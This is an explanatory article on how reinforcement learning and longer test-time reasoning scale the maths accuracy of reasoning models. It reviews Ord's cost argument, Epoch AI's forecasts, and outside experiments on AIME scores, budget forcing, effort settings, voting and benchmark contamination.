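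Several readers who commented on the essay thought it missed the main benefit of reinforcement learning, which they argued raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. One asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by giving the version from before reinforcement learning 100 times the test-time compute. Ord agreed that training makes much longer chains of thought useful, and said most of its benefit came from this, but he was concerned that users must then pay for those long chains. He and the commenters disagreed less about the mechanism than about whether harder tasks would be valuable enough to cover the cost.

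The discussion also produced a possible reason for the shallow training slope. If a model's answers grow in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. The slope would then depend on how a company trains its models, and keeping answers short could make it steeper.

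One commenter posted AI-written reviews of the essay, which objected that the millionfold estimate builds one uncertain conversion on another. Small changes in the conversion factors change the estimate a lot because they multiply the exponent. Ord's calculation is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 orders of magnitude. With conversion factors of 1.25 and 1.5 instead of 1.5 and 2, the result would be 3.75 orders of magnitude, or about 5,600 times.

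Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for tasks within a model's reach, more test-time compute often seems more efficient than more training. But it finds Ord's evidence thin because there are few data points and the original axes have no numbers. It also cites a study in which one training method had more than twice the slope of another, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it cost so little, so later methods may well have been more efficient.

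Epoch AI also objects to the assumption that high running costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same accuracy with only 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Falling prices counter the complaint that a capability will stay expensive, but a company that wants the best available model still has to pay the initial price.

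### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI had made a related forecast in May 2025, before Ord's essay. o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times the reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI reasoned that, at that pace, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

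How soon reinforcement learning could reach the scale of the largest training runs depended on how much compute it already used, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Epoch AI used DeepSeek's R1 as a guide, whose reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months.

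Growth in reinforcement learning compute has very probably slowed, though no leading company publishes the figures that would prove it. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), finds that total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning could grow faster than the total only while it was a small share of it. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the top companies could still expand their compute faster than the world's supply of AI computing grew, but that this might end within a few years as they came to use a much larger share of that supply.

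The possible slowdown in progress had not appeared by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

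Results from later in the year support the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the top score on this index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and has kept rising at that rate. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, large-scale reinforcement learning was still producing large gains well after o3.

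Ord's forecast is harder to judge because it was mainly about cost. In January 2026 the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains to growing reinforcement learning compute, which fits his allowance for another step or two. His broader conclusion, that longer answers were the only form of compute scaling left, looks wrong. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits that model to large bets on pre-training (the earlier training on text) as well as on reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI has not published what the reinforcement learning cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was still cheap.

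## Experiments by outside researchers on whether the curves hold

Outside researchers can't retrain o1 or set exactly how many tokens it uses to reason, so they have looked for OpenAI's two trends in open models, most of which are much smaller.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek published the closest counterpart to OpenAI's training plot. It tracks the 2024 AIME score of R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. In the January 2025 preprint, the score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the later journal article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports a final score of 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. The whole run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total.

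Accuracy rose with training, but some of the rise came from longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The curve also plots accuracy against training steps, not compute. Later steps use more compute because the answers are longer, so the curve can't show whether accuracy follows the logarithm of compute.

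The starting model also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early reinforcement learning trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate solutions generated with its finished model, R1.

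*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does measure compute. Its researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the pass rate R to the compute C with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME also rose consistently with training.

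The ceiling depended on the training method. For example, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased.

The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a straight stretch of a scaling plot is little help in predicting where the gains will stop. Suppose accuracy rises from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, as it does in o1's training plot. One S-curve through those two points starts near 0% and levels off near 100%, and another starts near 16.5% and levels off near 82.5%. Between the points, both stay within one percentage point of the straight line, which is less than a third of an AIME problem. After another hundredfold increase, the first curve would reach 88% and the second 80%, while the straight line would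 reach 99%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. For mathematics, both straight-line and S-curve forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute used to fit them. The Meta-led team also tested its forecasts for the 8-billion-parameter model up to twice the compute, and those for a larger model up to almost three times. OpenAI's training curves span 100-fold and 10,000-fold increases in compute, and no outside experiment has tested a forecast over such a range.

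### Forcing a model to think longer

To test the effect of longer thinking, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled its length with a method they call budget forcing. They first trained an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The trained model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer.

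To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the end marker once the token count reaches a limit, so the model has to answer with what it has so far. To lengthen it, the program replaces the end marker with the word "Wait" when the model is about to write the marker. The model then continues reasoning, often by checking its work. The program can do this several times in one answer.

On the 2024 AIME, the model solved 15 of 30 problems (50.0%) without forced continuation, 16 (53.3%) after two continuations and 17 (56.7%) at best. Each score comes from one run in which the model always chose its most likely next token. The gain had leveled off by six continuations, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

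Muennighoff and colleagues call this the first reproduction of OpenAI's test-time curves, but a gain of two problems is weak evidence for that. Two versions of their model differed by one problem on this exam, and their 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. The wide range of accuracies in their curve also comes partly from cutting the reasoning short, which can lower a model's accuracy even if extra thinking wouldn't raise it.

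Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They tested R1, several smaller models trained on R1's solutions, and two other open reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO, on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered every problem five times, and the researchers sorted the five answers by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a problem, the right ones were shorter on average.

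This result could occur even if extra thinking helps, because a model that starts down a wrong path often has to backtrack, so mistakes can be more common in long answers. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resampled answers until each one fell under a length limit: accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In one problem they inspected, the shorter answer took the right approach from the start, while the longer one backtracked a lot.

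A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues avoids this difficulty by lengthening existing answers. They removed the final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, 40 times in all. QwQ and the smallest R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became steadily less accurate. LIMO and the R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated. Every model corrected wrong answers less than 10% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model kept its original wrong answer in 72% of cases.

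Both studies make a model keep reasoning past the point where it would normally stop. They are good evidence that adding "Wait" can't extend a scaling curve indefinitely, but weaker evidence about models trained to use different amounts of thinking.

### Effort settings and length limits

OpenAI trained its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b to reason at low, medium or high effort. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) plots their AIME accuracy against the average length of their answers in tokens, which is the information missing from the o1 plots. The scores without tools were:

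| Model | Exam | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2024 | 56.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |

The gains are far larger than those from forced continuation. At high effort, the smaller model beat the larger one at medium effort by about 12 points on both exams, though it used an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem. OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as "log-linear", meaning that accuracy rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of reasoning length. Three effort levels are too few to distinguish a straight line from the middle of an S-curve. The measurements are OpenAI's own, although anyone can download the models and repeat the tests.

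More reasoning also partly replaces using Python. On the 2024 exam, access to Python raised the larger model's score by 19 points at low effort but by less than one point at high effort, where the score had little room to rise.

*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) used many more attempts per data point, giving a 1.7-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The researchers cut the model's answers off at seven limits between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the computation used. Accuracy rose by 1.79 percentage points per doubling of computation, or about 6 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 30 for o1. Percentage points understate the small model's progress because its scores were so low, but even in log-odds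 its slope was only about half of o1's.

Some of that slope probably reflects answers that hit the token limit before the model had finished. When You and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, accuracy levelled off at about 12%. They had trained the model on texts of at most 16,384 tokens, which may be why longer answers stopped helping.

Their results also show that a steeper line doesn't always mean a better model. They tested versions that pass each token through some or all of their layers more than once. Existing designs of this kind gained 2.1 to 2.3 points per doubling of compute, more than the standard model, but were less accurate at every compute level they shared with it. Their own new design had both a steeper line and higher accuracy.

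### Where repeated sampling levels off

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores on the 2024 AIME for single attempts and for a vote over 64 attempts. The last column of the table below gives the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in attempts. The first four models are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
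| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 0.35 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% | 0.57 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 0.28 |

Voting helps some of these models much more than it helped o1, which gained 0.30 in log-odds per tenfold increase, but none gains nearly as much as the 1.39 o1 gained from longer thinking. The 7-billion-parameter model matches o1's voting score of 83.3%, and all but the smallest model end up between 83% and 87%.

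R1 solved 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%) at least once in 64 attempts, one more than it solved by voting. A perfect checker would therefore have added one problem. Solving the other three would have required many more attempts or a better model.

Other experiments compare voting with longer thinking at a similar amount of compute. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts use more tokens than one R1 attempt, but voting over them improved the results only minimally. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a fairer test, since R1 and GPT-4o are very different models. They let the Qwen model from which they had built s1 vote over as many as 64 attempts, and it still did not match s1.

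The comparison can change for models that already reason at length. Zeng and colleagues found that, for the same number of tokens, fresh attempts were much more likely than repeated revisions to include a right answer. With the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, revision stopped helping at about 10,000 tokens, but a vote over 16 attempts raised accuracy from about 60% to 73%. They improved accuracy slightly more for most of the models by dividing each answer's vote count by the logarithm of its average length, which favors answers the model reached quickly.

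The results of these experiments are consistent with each other if thinking longer is the better use of compute up to roughly the length a model has learned to use, and making more attempts is better beyond that length.

### How much of the gain comes from thinking

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and writes longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Epoch AI's data to try to separate these two effects for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He drew a line through the model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the older model's answer length. He attributed this gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

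On a mock AIME, training accounted for 4 points and longer thinking for 45. On a set of hard mathematics problems, where the answers became up to 30 times as long, training accounted for 6 points and longer thinking for 28. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 9 and 15 points.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic started from a better model, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain. Ord also accepts that a straight line is doubtful on the mock AIME, because the older model scored close to zero. With an S-curve, training would account for more of the gain, but still less than half.

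Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and credited about half of the gain to training and half to thinking. They counted all of the improvement from the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as an effect of training. But they acknowledged that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as the older model's. Ord credits the benefit of that extra length to thinking.

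His comparison at equal length is better for working out costs. The jump in DeepSeek's run suggests that training and longer answers work together, so either way of splitting the improvement between them is somewhat artificial as an explanation of what caused it.

### Scores on newer exams

The 2024 AIME took place before DeepSeek and OpenAI finished collecting training text for R1 and gpt-oss, so these models may have seen its problems. The training data for DeepSeek's base model includes text up to July 2024. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that this does not catch paraphrases. DeepSeek also used the AIME as its main benchmark during development, which can favor designs that suit the exam even if the model has memorized none of the problems.

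Scores on the 2025 exam are a check on the 2024 results. R1 fell from 79.8% in 2024 to 75% in 2025, while o1 rose from 79.2% to 80%. All six gpt-oss scores fell, by between 0.4 and 7.9 points, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini fell by 3 points or less.

Memorised problems or a harder exam could explain these drops. A harder exam should also have lowered the scores of o1 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o rose from 9.3% to about 13%. The small standard model that You and colleagues trained scored 11.0% on the 2024 exam, 13.0% on 2025 and 11.9% on 2026, which also gives no sign that the later exams were harder. But most of the changes amount to one or two problems. For the two small DeepSeek models discussed earlier, the choice of problems alone would give the difference between two years' scores a standard error of about 9 points. Chance may be enough to explain the drops, and the scores don't show which explanation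 is right.

DeepSeek's test is also relevant to OpenAI's claim that o1 would qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the December 2024 version of o1 averaged 141.0 out of 150 on the AMC 12 and 12.0 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME. Without any re-ranking, these scores give an index of 261, which is above even the highest 2025 cutoff of 251.5. It is unclear how DeepSeek obtained the two scores, because it took o1's results on other tests from official reports.

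Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the test-time curves, since a model can reproduce a memorised answer without much reasoning. The training text for gpt-oss ends in June 2024, eight months before the 2025 exam. Moving from low to high effort still raised the smaller model's score on that exam from 37.1% to 91.7%, a slightly larger gain than on the 2024 problems.
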